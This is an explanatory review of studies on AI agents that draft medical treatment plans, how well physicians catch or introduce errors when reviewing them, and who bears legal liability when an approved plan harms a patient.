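Researchers have since repeated this kind of comparison with language models, usually judging them against a tumour board, a meeting at which surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and other specialists agree on a patient's treatment. Agreement with the board depends heavily on the model. *Evolution of publicly available large language models for complex decision-making*, an early comparison on breast cancer, found that agreement for invasive cancers ranged from 23.5% for Google's Bard to 70.6% for GPT-4. *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors*, a more recent comparison, also found a wide gap between two models, one of which was more cautious.

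The kind of case may matter even more. *Assessment of decision-making with locally run and web-based large language models* used 25 simulated cases of head and neck cancer. ChatGPT-4o agreed with the board in 84% of them and Llama 3 in 92%. In a later study, *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, two models that ran on the hospital's own computers advised on 17 real patients as their cases came up. Their first-choice treatment matched the board's in only 35% and 41% of cases.

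The drop is large but hard to interpret. The later study used different, fairly small models, and with only 17 patients, the true rate for the first model could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 62%. Some fall in agreement was to be expected, though, because simulated cases are tidier than real ones. One model also disagreed with the board in 41% of cases about whether treatment should aim to cure the patient or relieve symptoms, which is a much more serious difference than a choice between two similar drugs.

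For one of the 17 patients, a model flagged a follow-up examination that nobody had done, and the board improved its recommendation. Under a measure of agreement alone, this case would have counted as a failure.

### Agents that work through a whole case

Most of the models in these comparisons received a case summary and wrote an answer. An agent has to choose its own steps, which gives it more chances to make mistakes but also lets it look things up.

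Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making*, gave GPT-4 tools for cancer care. It could measure tumours on scans, predict mutations from tissue slides, search medical databases and retrieve guidelines. They tested it on 20 simulated patients, mostly with cancers of the digestive system, and four experts judged the answers without seeing each other's ratings.

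The experts had listed 109 points that good answers should include. GPT-4 alone covered 30.3% of them, and the agent covered 87.2%. Of the 245 passages in the agent's answers, the experts judged 223 correct, 16 wrong but not harmful, and six harmful. Six harmful passages across 20 patients is a lot if nobody checks them. The citations were weaker than the advice, and almost a quarter did not support the text. Of 257, the experts judged 194 correct, 59 irrelevant to the statement they were attached to, and four wrong. *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a review, calls the study evidence of technical feasibility, not of clinical effectiveness.

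Ferber also led the evaluation of MIRA, the agent that works in a simulated record system (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026, *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*). MIRA ran on GPT-4o, with another OpenAI model to help it plan. The team tested it on the records of 574 emergency patients from a Boston hospital, each with one of eight conditions, such as appendicitis or pneumonia. A separate AI played the patient and used the notes to answer MIRA's questions.

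On 311 of the cases, the team compared MIRA with four experienced German physicians who used the same tools. MIRA made the right diagnosis in 87.8% of cases and the physicians in 78.1%. MIRA's prescriptions also followed guidelines more often, by an average of 35 percentage points. The simulator may explain part of that gap, since doctors unfamiliar with it could easily forget to order fluids they would give by habit in their own hospital. The prescription comparison covered only patients whom both MIRA and the physicians had diagnosed correctly, so it left out any plan that treated the wrong disease.

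A physician then checked MIRA's prescriptions for 56 patients and found no dangerous drug interactions, allergy conflicts or doses unsuitable for the patient's kidneys. This is encouraging, but with only 56 patients, the true rate of such errors could still be about 5%. A plan also passed if nothing in the record contradicted it, so the heart failure plan would probably have passed.

The same 56 patients had 468 prescriptions. The physician judged the dose wrong in 11 and the route wrong in 15, for example a drug prescribed by mouth instead of into a vein. About 98% of doses and 97% of routes were therefore correct, but if each route error was in a different patient's plan, about one plan in four had a wrong route. A pharmacist would catch many of these errors.

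Most importantly for an agent that would work alone, the team removed cases with missing information: records without a history, an examination, blood tests or the necessary scans, and another 26 that physicians excluded after reading them. This was reasonable, because nobody can grade a diagnosis that the data don't support. But in a real emergency department, the agent would meet such patients and have to notice what was missing.

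### AMIE in simulated visits and a real clinic

AMIE has had the most thorough testing against primary care doctors. Palepu and colleagues compared it with 21 doctors on 100 scenarios in five specialties. Actors played the patients by text chat over three visits, and their symptoms and test results changed between visits. Many scenarios involved several diseases or a patient who was not entirely truthful. Ten specialists rated the plans without knowing whether AMIE or a doctor had written them.

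At the first visit, the specialists considered 88% of AMIE's plans appropriate overall, compared with 74% of the doctors'. The difference was not significant at later visits. AMIE's clearest advantage was in how precisely it specified treatments. Each cell in the table gives AMIE's percentage first, then the doctors'.

| Specialists' favourable ratings | First visit | Second visit | Third visit |
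|---|---|---|---|
| Treatments precise enough | 94% / 67% | 90% / 70% | 91% / 70% |
| Treatments in line with guidelines | 89% / 75% | 91% / 76% | 93% / 81% |
| Tests precise enough | 91% / 91% | 99% / 84% | 100% / 88% |

The set-up suited AMIE because the team wrote each scenario around two guidelines and put both in a library that AMIE and the doctors could search, and no doctor can read several 30–50-page documents during a chat. Precision is also easier for a machine, which can type out every dose without fatigue. On a separate test of drug knowledge, with reference material available, AMIE answered only 73.8% of the easier questions correctly and the doctors 67.4%.

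AMIE seems to be better at diagnosis than at treatment. In a small pilot for *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), a newer version held video visits with actors. An automated grader gave it 97.5% for diagnosis and clinical reasoning but 62.5% for treatment. Primary care doctors scored 76.2% and 67.5%, and their lead on treatment was well within the margin of error.

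The clinic trial by Brodeur and colleagues is the strongest test so far because the patients were real. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent but not emergency problems chatted with AMIE before an appointment at a primary care practice in Boston. AMIE, running on Gemini 2.5, wrote a treatment plan for each patient, which the researchers showed to neither the patient nor the doctor. Three physicians later compared AMIE's plan with the doctor's for each of the 98 patients who kept their appointments. They were not told which plan was AMIE's, and when they guessed, they were right only 59% of the time.

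AMIE's plans and the doctors' plans did not differ significantly in appropriateness or safety, but the doctors' plans were significantly more practical and cost-effective. AMIE's result is impressive because it had only the conversation to go on, while the doctors could also examine the patient and read the chart. However, the doctors had usually seen AMIE's summary and list of possible diagnoses before the visit, which may have improved their plans. A study of 98 patients can also miss a difference in safety that would matter across thousands.

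The trial also left out some of the patients who are hardest to plan for. It excluded pregnancy and mental health problems and accepted only people with a single main complaint. The participants were younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients. A woman with heart failure and two other chronic diseases could have taken part if she had come in with a sore throat, but the trial would not have tested whether AMIE could manage her heart failure.

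### The best and least tested parts of planning

Researchers have tested one part of planning fairly well, which is choosing a treatment for a single problem when the case description contains the important facts. The Stanford cases, MIRA's emergency patients and AMIE's scenarios all cover this task, with different models and raters. The best systems do it about as well as doctors, and sometimes better. Newer models will probably improve on many of these results, since several of the studies used models as old as GPT-4.

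The evidence on collecting information is thinner. MIRA listed each patient's home medicines by asking a simulated patient, and it found 95.2% of the drugs on record. If the misses were independent, an agent with this accuracy would miss at least one drug in 39% of patients who take ten. Real patients also forget names and doses, whereas the simulated one answered from a written note. None of the main studies tested whether an agent would search another hospital's records, or would stop if it could not search them.

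Plans for people with several chronic diseases need more testing as well. AMIE's simulated visits included such patients, but the published averages combine their results with those from simpler cases. The Boston trial and the Watson studies both suggest that the practical side of plans is also weak. An agent needs information about what the patient can afford and what the clinic can arrange, which guidelines rarely contain.

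Patient outcomes are the least tested part. Ardic's November 2026 review of the field found mostly technical tests and early prototypes, and few studies that followed agents in routine care. The longest simulated treatment in these studies had three visits about two days apart, and the actors pretended that more time had passed. To find out whether an agent could manage the woman's heart failure, researchers would have to follow patients like her for months, with their real, scattered records, and count hospital admissions and drug reactions.

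## Whether physicians catch errors and improve the plans

A hospital that can't wait for outcome studies has to estimate how physician review would change its agent's plans. The inequality for the blood pressure drug compared the errors physicians catch with the time review takes and the delay it causes, but it left out the sound plans that physicians make worse.

Let $p$ be the share of plans with a serious error, $d$ the share of those errors that the physician corrects, and $h$ the share of sound plans that the physician spoils. Review leaves fewer flawed plans than before when

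$$p \cdot d > (1 - p) \cdot h.$$

Suppose physicians correct 60% of serious errors and spoil 1% of sound plans. The table applies these hypothetical rates to 1,000 plans from each of two agents.

| Per 1,000 plans (hypothetical) | Weaker agent, $p$ = 5% | Better agent, $p$ = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed before review | 50 | 5 |
| Errors the physician corrects | 30 | 3 |
| Sound plans the physician spoils | 9.5 | 10 |
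| Flawed after review | 29.5 | 12 |

The physicians' check goes from useful to harmful between the two columns only because the agent has improved, since the physicians are equally good in both.

With these values, review breaks even when $p = h/(d+h)$, or about 1.6%. In the Stanford benchmark described earlier, even the best system made potentially severe errors in 2.9% of cases, so review would still have helped. But those cases were harder than most, and the rate for simpler ones could be well below 1.6%.

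The inequality also treats spoiled plans and missed errors as equally harmful. If spoiled plans were on average a fifth as harmful, the break-even point would fall to about 0.3%, and review would be worthwhile for both agents. A hospital therefore needs to know how harmful physicians' changes are as well as how many they make.

### Physicians who receive wrong advice

Researchers can estimate $d$ by planting errors in AI advice and counting how often physicians reach the right answer anyway. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) did this with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and judging its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of them, chosen at random, the recommendations contained deliberate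 errors in three of the cases.

Physicians given unaltered advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given altered advice. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the physicians given altered advice were right in about 62% of the three cases with planted errors. That would put $d$ close to the 60% in the table.

The true figure may well be lower for physicians approving plans. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of the right answers probably came from people who never saw the error, whereas a physician has to read a plan to approve it. Errors were also far more common in the trial than they should be in a clinic, and a physician who meets one flawed plan in 200 will probably be less alert.

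The trial can't show how much of the gap was automation bias, because no group worked without AI. Some physicians may have got a case wrong because it was hard and they lacked the correct advice that the others received. The errors may not have misled them at all. (In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, physicians who saw cues about the advice's reliability scored 7.6 percentage points higher.)

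Experience seems to protect physicians from wrong AI suggestions, though it is unclear how much. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82% and 46% of the time, respectively. Every image came with a suggestion, so this experiment also lacks a comparison with unaided performance.

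A more recent experiment tested decisions about what to do for the patient, which is closer to reviewing a treatment plan. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast imaging reports, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. The residents chose between options such as a biopsy and a routine scan a year later. The ten junior residents' accuracy fell from 77.3% with correct estimates to 45.3% with wrong ones, while the ten senior residents' accuracy barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%.

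The senior residents may have resisted better than Dratsch's experienced radiologists because the errors were so large. Each wrong estimate was off by at least 33 percentage points, and the same report contained findings that contradicted it. The heart failure plan came with no such findings.

Another difficulty with prior approval is that physicians usually see the AI's answer before forming their own judgement. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which physicians deferred more to an AI's recommendation when they saw it first. Deference was particularly strong when an explanation came first. Explanations also don't reliably help physicians notice bad advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians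 less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

### Edits to messages and notes

Physicians already review AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts. In live pilots, clinicians used the drafting tools infrequently, and nearly all drafts needed editing before being sent. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports that a Dartmouth team analysed more than 146,000 primary care conversations and found that AI drafts often missed clinical context.

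So physicians do change what the AI writes, at least while the tools are new. But the number of edits is a poor guide to $d$, because a physician can reword a message and still leave a wrong dose in place. In Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems*, the researcher Danielle Bitterman warns that providers could miss harmful errors as they rely more on language models.

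The best result for human review comes from notes produced by speech recognition software. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in these notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of almost 90% and far better than the physicians in Qazi's trial managed. But a doctor checking a dictated note has a large advantage because they remember what they said. If the software turns "no chest pain" into "chest pain", the doctor knows it is wrong without looking anything up.

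The same review notes that omissions may be especially hard to find, and most of the severe errors in the Stanford benchmark were omissions. Suppose a physician corrects 90% of the wrong statements in a set of plans but only 30% of the omissions. If 80% of the errors are omissions, $d$ is 42%. A hospital that tested its physicians only with planted wrong statements, such as overdoses, would estimate $d$ at 90%.

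### A trial that found no sign of copying

Experiments with planted errors could overstate how readily physicians copy AI in ordinary work. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for copying in real consultations. Their trial included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. About two-thirds of the patients, chosen at random, first chatted with PreA, a chatbot that takes a history and sends the specialist a report with possible diagnoses and tests. For the other patients, the specialist's report gave only age and sex.

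If specialists had been copying from PreA, their notes on patients who used it should have looked different from their other notes. The team tried to classify the notes by whether the patient had used PreA, but the results were close to chance. The notes also didn't differ detectably in any of five areas, including the treatment plan. This is good evidence that physicians don't always let an AI report determine their thinking.

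The PreA study provides much less evidence about whether the specialists would have caught a mistake. The team planted no errors, and PreA's reports rarely disagreed with what the specialists wrote. On diagnoses, for example, the two substantially agreed in 66.7% of cases, and most of the remaining notes had nothing to compare. If a specialist would have written much the same thing anyway, it is hard to tell whether they copied the report. PreA's reports also concentrated on the history, diagnosis and tests, so any effect on treatment would have been indirect.

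The specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on each PreA report, which is little time to check it. But they then spent about three minutes with the patient and could ask about anything that seemed odd, which a cardiologist approving plans from a queue can't do.

### Right answers that physicians overrule

Few experiments allow an estimate of both $d$ and $h$. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) includes counts detailed enough to work out both. In the study, 46 physicians in dermatology answered multiple-choice questions, many about diagnosis or treatment. After answering, each physician saw the answer from CORA, an AI system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites its sources. The physician could then keep or change their own answer.

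CORA helped the physicians raise their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

A hospital deciding whether to require review would instead ask whether the physicians improved on CORA. The counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians' final answers were right in 31 of the 92 decisions that CORA got wrong, so $d$ was about 34%. Their final answers were wrong in 67 of the 644 decisions that CORA got right, so $h$ was about 10%. Replacing CORA's answers with the physicians' final answers would have fixed 31 errors and added 67.

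These figures probably overstate $h$ for prior approval. The physicians had already committed to an answer, and most of the 67 losses came from keeping a wrong answer after seeing CORA's correct one. A physician who starts from a finished plan has less reason to resist it, so they might also correct fewer of its errors.

CORA's measured accuracy may also be inflated, because the questions came from existing benchmarks that the underlying model could have seen in training. On open-ended questions from newer case reports, CORA was right only 62.2% of the time with a model from the Llama 4 family, which the physician experiment also used. At the same $d$ and $h$, physician review improves accuracy once the AI is wrong more than about 24% of the time, so it would have improved those answers.

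Citations had a mixed effect. When CORA was wrong and the physician had started with the right answer, physicians who saw no support for CORA in the citations kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases, compared with eight of 23 when they thought a citation supported CORA. The heart failure plan's genuine citations would likewise make it hard for physicians to reject.

Physicians also reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies on the topic found this "algorithm aversion", and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) describes physicians who trusted wrong outputs and distrusted right ones. They made both mistakes less often with an agent whose tool use they could verify than with a model that only showed its reasoning.

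### Physicians with AI, and AI alone

Trials in which physicians use AI as an assistant show a similar pattern. In an early trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, according to Sánchez.

Goh and colleagues' 2025 trial is more relevant to treatment plans because it tested management decisions, such as choices about tests, treatment and follow-up. The 92 physicians worked through written cases, some with GPT-4 and some with only their usual resources. GPT-4 raised scores by about 6.5 percentage points, but physicians using it took around two minutes longer per case. *AI Consilium* notes that physicians with GPT-4 did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone.

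A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, also summarised in *AI Consilium*, had a similar result, even though GPT-4 is now an old model and physicians have had more practice with such tools. Physicians made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs. Again, physicians with AI were not clearly better than AI alone. In a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, cited by Medical Economics, teams of physicians and AI also did no better than AI alone.

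These results suggest that two opinions are not necessarily better than one. They don't settle whether physicians should have to approve AI-written plans, because writing a plan with an AI's help is a different task from checking a finished plan for dangerous mistakes. Average scores can also hide the most important cases. A physician who made 20 plans slightly worse but prevented one fatal prescription would be worth having, even though the average score would fall.

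Sánchez reviews a Swedish breast-screening trial of about 106,000 women, in which AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. The radiologists could see the original images, but a physician approving an agent's plan may see only the agent's account of the patient. The trial also had no group in which AI read the images alone, so it did not measure how much the radiologists added.

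There is some evidence that $d$ could fall over time. In a study of colonoscopy, after doctors began using AI routinely, their detection rate for adenomas, a kind of precancerous growth, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% in procedures without AI. Sánchez treats this as a signal rather than proof, because other changes can affect a before-and-after comparison. If physicians' planning skills declined in the same way, a hospital that measured $d$ in the agent's first month would have to measure it again.

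### How guardrailed AMIE prepares a case

In July 2025, Vedadi and colleagues published a study of Google's guardrailed AMIE, a version that is not allowed to give patients individual medical advice. The study comes closest to testing prior approval, because physicians received finished drafts and had to decide whether to send them.

Three agents, all running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, prepare each case. The dialogue agent interviews the patient by text. It starts with a broad history, then lists possible diagnoses and asks questions to help distinguish between them. Before each question, it updates its summary of what the patient has said. At the end, it shows the patient the summary, asks for corrections, and explains that a physician will review the conversation.

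The guardrail agent compares each reply with a detailed definition of individual advice and a set of examples, and can rewrite the reply up to three times. Vedadi and colleagues added this agent because a patient worried about cancer will naturally ask for a diagnosis, and a model trained to be helpful may give one.

The note-writing agent then turns the transcript into a standard medical note. It writes the patient's own account first, then any measurements, the likely diagnoses and the plan, so that each part can draw on the ones before it. Finally, it drafts the message to the patient. All of this then appears on the review screen described earlier.

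### Sixty simulated patients

The team tested the arrangement on 60 invented cases, split evenly between conditions that British guidance expects physician associates to handle independently and conditions that it does not. Actors played each patient three times: once with AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians had to follow the same rule against giving advice as AMIE and write the same kind of note and message.

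Twenty primary care physicians with more experience, a median of 12 years in practice, then reviewed the cases. They did not know whether AMIE or a clinician had conducted the interview. The team told them to act as if they would be responsible for what happened to the patient. A separate panel of 19 physicians rated the interviews, the notes before and after editing, and the reviewers' decisions.

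AMIE mostly kept to the rule against giving individual advice. Raters found none in 90.0% of its interviews, compared with 91.7% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 71.7% for the early-career physicians. AMIE also asked about 64.2% of the warning symptoms that the case writers had listed, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for the two groups of clinicians.

The reviewing physicians accepted AMIE's message to the patient, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases. They spent about 40% less time on each case than physicians had spent on a full text consultation in an earlier study. Because the comparison is across studies, it is only a rough guide to the time a clinic would save. Reviewing AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians', probably because AMIE's notes were wordier.

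### What the physicians' edits changed

The panel judged that the physician had made the right decision about the message in only half of AMIE's cases, and that in 43.3% the physician had not edited the message appropriately. These judgements suggest that the high acceptance rate does not mean the drafts were nearly always fine or that the physicians had fixed whatever was wrong.

The physicians' edits reduced the diagnostic quality of AMIE's drafts more often than they improved it. Of 60 cases, 13 got worse (21.7%), four improved (6.7%) and 43 stayed the same. The physicians improved drafts from other clinicians more often, in 20% of the early-career physicians' cases and 16.7% of the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants'.

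The $p$, $d$, $h$ model would predict roughly this. AMIE's leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of cases, according to an automated grader, compared with 53.3% for the early-career physicians and 63.3% for the other clinicians. When drafts are better, physicians have fewer errors to correct and more good content that they could make worse. Vedadi and colleagues also suggest regression to the mean as an explanation, since almost any change to a very good draft is more likely to lower its rating than raise it. The 13 worse cases are therefore not a count of dangerous mistakes or a direct estimate of $h$.

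The results for treatment plans were less clear than those for diagnosis. Editing did not significantly improve how appropriate the plans were, but it did less harm. The physicians tended to make AMIE's choice of tests worse and its follow-up arrangements better. AMIE was already strong on tests, while the nurse practitioners and physician assistants were better at planning follow-up.

AMIE's plans had plenty of room for improvement. By the automated grader's count, they covered only 38.5% of the next steps that the case writers had listed, though the two groups of clinicians covered slightly less, at 32.9% and 34.1%. The reviewing physicians found a clinically significant reason to edit half of AMIE's plans, more often than for the diagnosis or the message, and they often added an urgent test or a higher level of care. But the panel did not rate the edited plans as significantly more appropriate.

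Physicians were much better at removing invented facts. These appeared in AMIE's notes about as often as misremembered facts appeared in clinicians' notes, and the team found from the edits that physicians consistently corrected AMIE's errors. The transcript was on the same screen, so a physician who doubted a statement could check it in seconds. As with dictated notes, people seem to correct errors well when they have something reliable to compare the draft with.

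### The limits of the AMIE study

Vedadi and colleagues say that their experiment does not reproduce how clinics work. The patients were actors, the conversations were by text, and each case had a known answer. Neither the clinicians who did the interviews nor the physicians who reviewed their work had been trained for these unusual tasks, so both groups might do better with practice. The scores are therefore weaker evidence of how AMIE compares with the clinicians than they appear.

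The ratings may also have understated the value of the edits. A physician might shorten a note for a colleague, reword it for billing or add a warning for the patient, and a rater with a different purpose might see no improvement. Doctors also disagree about how cautious to be. If a reviewer sends a patient to hospital and the rater would have waited a day, the edit counts against the reviewer even though both choices are defensible.

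A more important limitation for prior approval is that the screen gave the physicians too few ways to contact the patient or escalate care, as they said in interviews afterwards. They could ask for a follow-up consultation, but could not send a quick question and wait for the answer. A physician with a telephone might have a higher $d$ than these reviewers did. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and employed all its authors, though the unflattering results on editing suggest that the paper was not meant to promote physician review.

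### AMIE under supervision in real care

AMIE has since talked to real patients, in the Boston clinic trial that compared its hidden treatment plans with those of the patients' doctors. An internal medicine physician watched every conversation live over a shared screen and could interrupt if the patient was in danger or distress, if AMIE's advice might cause harm, or if the patient asked to stop. This version of AMIE was allowed to tell patients about possible diagnoses, with a disclaimer that they should discuss them with their doctor.

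Brodeur and colleagues report that supervisors did not have to stop any of the 100 conversations with AMIE. With a sample of that size, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%. AMIE did make smaller errors, which supervisors corrected with the patient after the chat. Its list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases, and the patients' doctors said that its summaries helped them prepare.

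The trial is reassuring about the conversations, but a hospital can't learn much from it about $d$ or $h$ for treatment plans. Neither the supervisors' task nor the doctors' visit involved reviewing AMIE's plans, so no physician edited them. Watching every conversation from start to finish would also be expensive for a clinic, and asynchronous review was designed to avoid that expense.

Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announced a larger study with Included Health, an American healthcare provider, and the company's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes it as ongoing. Random assignment would allow a fair comparison between patients whose care did and did not involve the AI. To estimate $d$ and $h$ as well, researchers would have to save each plan as the AI wrote it and as the physician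 approved it, then have independent experts judge both versions against what later happened to the patient.

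## Who is liable when an approved plan causes harm

If a mistake in a treatment plan hurts a patient, lawyers will want to know how it got into the plan and who could have removed it. A hospital that saves both the agent's draft and the version the physician approved will have evidence of this. American law lets the patient sue several people and companies at once, and a court can divide the damages among them.

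No court appears to have published a decision yet on harm from a treatment plan that an AI agent wrote. Anyone predicting how such a case would end has to rely on older rules, a few related cases and experiments with mock jurors.

### Negligence, defective products and hospitals

Most claims against doctors are for negligence. The patient has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). Doctors owe this duty to the patients they treat, so the dispute is usually about breach and causation.

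A court decides whether there was a breach by comparing the doctor's conduct with the standard of care, so a bad outcome alone is not a breach. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports that American courts traditionally asked what other doctors normally do, but some now ask what a reasonable physician would have done. The standard also changes with practice. An opinion piece on KevinMD (2026) argues that what a reasonably prudent psychiatrist does increasingly includes how they oversee AI.

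In a product liability claim, the patient tries to show that the manufacturer's product was defective, for example because its design was unreasonably dangerous or its warnings were inadequate. In many states, a patient who challenges the design has to describe a safer one that the company could reasonably have used. Courts haven't settled whether software on its own counts as a product. Makers of drugs and medical devices can usually meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient, and the developer of an agent might claim the same protection if a physician approves every plan.

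A hospital generally has to pay for its employees' negligence, even if its managers did nothing wrong. It can also be negligent itself, for example by buying unsafe equipment or giving staff too little time to do their work safely.

Contracts can then shift the cost through an indemnification clause, in which one party promises to cover another's losses. For example, a clinic might agree to reimburse the developer for any claim over the agent's plans, though the patient can still sue either of them.

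### Three versions of the heart failure case

Suppose the cardiologist approves the sacubitril/valsartan and the woman's throat swells. Causation would be fairly easy to prove, because angioedema is a recognised effect of the drug and she would have mentioned her earlier reaction if anyone had asked. The dispute would be about breach. Her lawyer would say that the label rules out the drug for patients with her history and that asking about it takes ten seconds. The cardiologist would say that the allergy list showed no such reaction and that most doctors rely on it. The woman probably has the better argument, since the danger is serious and the question is easy to ask.

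She could also sue the developer, arguing that a safer agent would have stopped when it had not searched other hospitals' records, or that the developer never warned clinics about this gap. The developer would reply that a cardiologist reviewed the plan and could have rejected it. The clinic might also be negligent if it allowed only one minute to review each plan, or if it knew about the gap and did nothing.

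Now suppose she never had angioedema, so the plan is right, but the cardiologist rejects it for no good reason. Eight months later, she is in hospital with worsening heart failure. Breach may be easy to argue, because the guidelines and the agent both recommended the drug, but causation is much harder. Suppose 20% of patients like her need hospital care within a year without the drug, and 16% need it with the drug (invented numbers). The drug would then prevent four of every 20 admissions, so the chance that it would have prevented hers is about 20%. Civil claims generally require more than 50%, though some states allow partial damages for losing a chance of a better outcome.

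When the harm is a gradual decline, doctors who override a plan may face less legal risk than they fear, because such harm is harder to trace to one decision than a missed cancer or brain bleed.

In the last version, the clinic lets the agent start the drug as a delegated action, and no physician sees the plan. A claim against the cardiologist would have to concern something earlier, such as agreeing to a rule allowing an agent to start a drug that can close the airway. The clinic is a more obvious target, because it chose to delegate a dangerous decision. The developer can no longer say that a doctor checked the plan.

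A court would also have to decide how to classify the agent legally. If the court treated it as equipment, the woman would have to prove that the clinic was careless or the product was defective. If the court treated it like an employee, the clinic would have to pay for the agent's negligence even if its managers had been careful. This would be much better for her, but courts have little experience of judging whether software was negligent.

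### The few cases so far

*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The software's developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. A developer whose agent's plans require a doctor's prior approval would probably try the same defence. But the case was about screening, and courts in other states don't have to follow it.

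Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are holding companies that design, train and deploy AI responsible for what it does. This trend may reach medicine slowly. According to Medical Economics (2025), physicians and health systems carry most of the liability for now, while manufacturers are comparatively sheltered. Surgeons interviewed for research covered in the article mostly doubted that a manufacturer would bear much liability without a clear defect.

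A patient might also complain that nobody mentioned the AI. According to legal scholar Sara Gerke in Medical Economics, current informed consent law doesn't necessarily require doctors to disclose that they used AI in most cases.

Injuries may have occurred despite the shortage of rulings. Most malpractice cases settle privately, and those that go to court can take years, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. A hospital could already have paid a patient over an AI-written plan without the public hearing about it.

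### What mock jurors think of doctors who use AI

Researchers have asked members of the public to judge hypothetical cases. In March 2020, Tobia and colleagues gave American adults a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. In the story, an AI system recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg. The physician accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms the patient in every version.

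Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. The team analysed 1,356 responses after excluding about a third of the participants, mostly for failing comprehension checks.

Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts where American courts use juries, so physicians' opinions matter more in Germany. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received. A higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

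| Dose the physician gave | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Unusual dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Unusual | Same dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Unusual | Standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

In 2020, Americans rated the same dose about 1.2 points higher when the AI had recommended it, compared with about 0.4 points in the later experiment. Attitudes to AI may have changed, or the two samples may have differed. In both experiments, the safest choice for a physician worried about lawsuits was to accept advice that matched standard care. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, rejecting it gave the physician no clear advantage.

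This result complicates the case for prior approval. The heart failure plan looked like standard care and had an AI's support, the combination American jurors found most reasonable. The patient's lawyer would have to convince jurors that the drug was never standard care for someone with her history.

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a study in *NEJM AI*, led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University, in which mock jurors judged radiologists who had missed something. When the AI had flagged a brain bleed that the radiologist missed, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient. For a missed lung cancer, 78.7% did. Both figures were higher than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist. Fewer jurors sided with the patient if they learned the AI's error rate, presumably because they realised that its warnings were often false alarms.

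In March 2026, the group published another experiment with 282 mock jurors, again about a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found that a radiologist who read the scan once, with the AI's result already available, had failed in their duty of care. The figure fell to 53% when the radiologist read the scan before and after seeing the AI's result, according to Penn State. The patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions.

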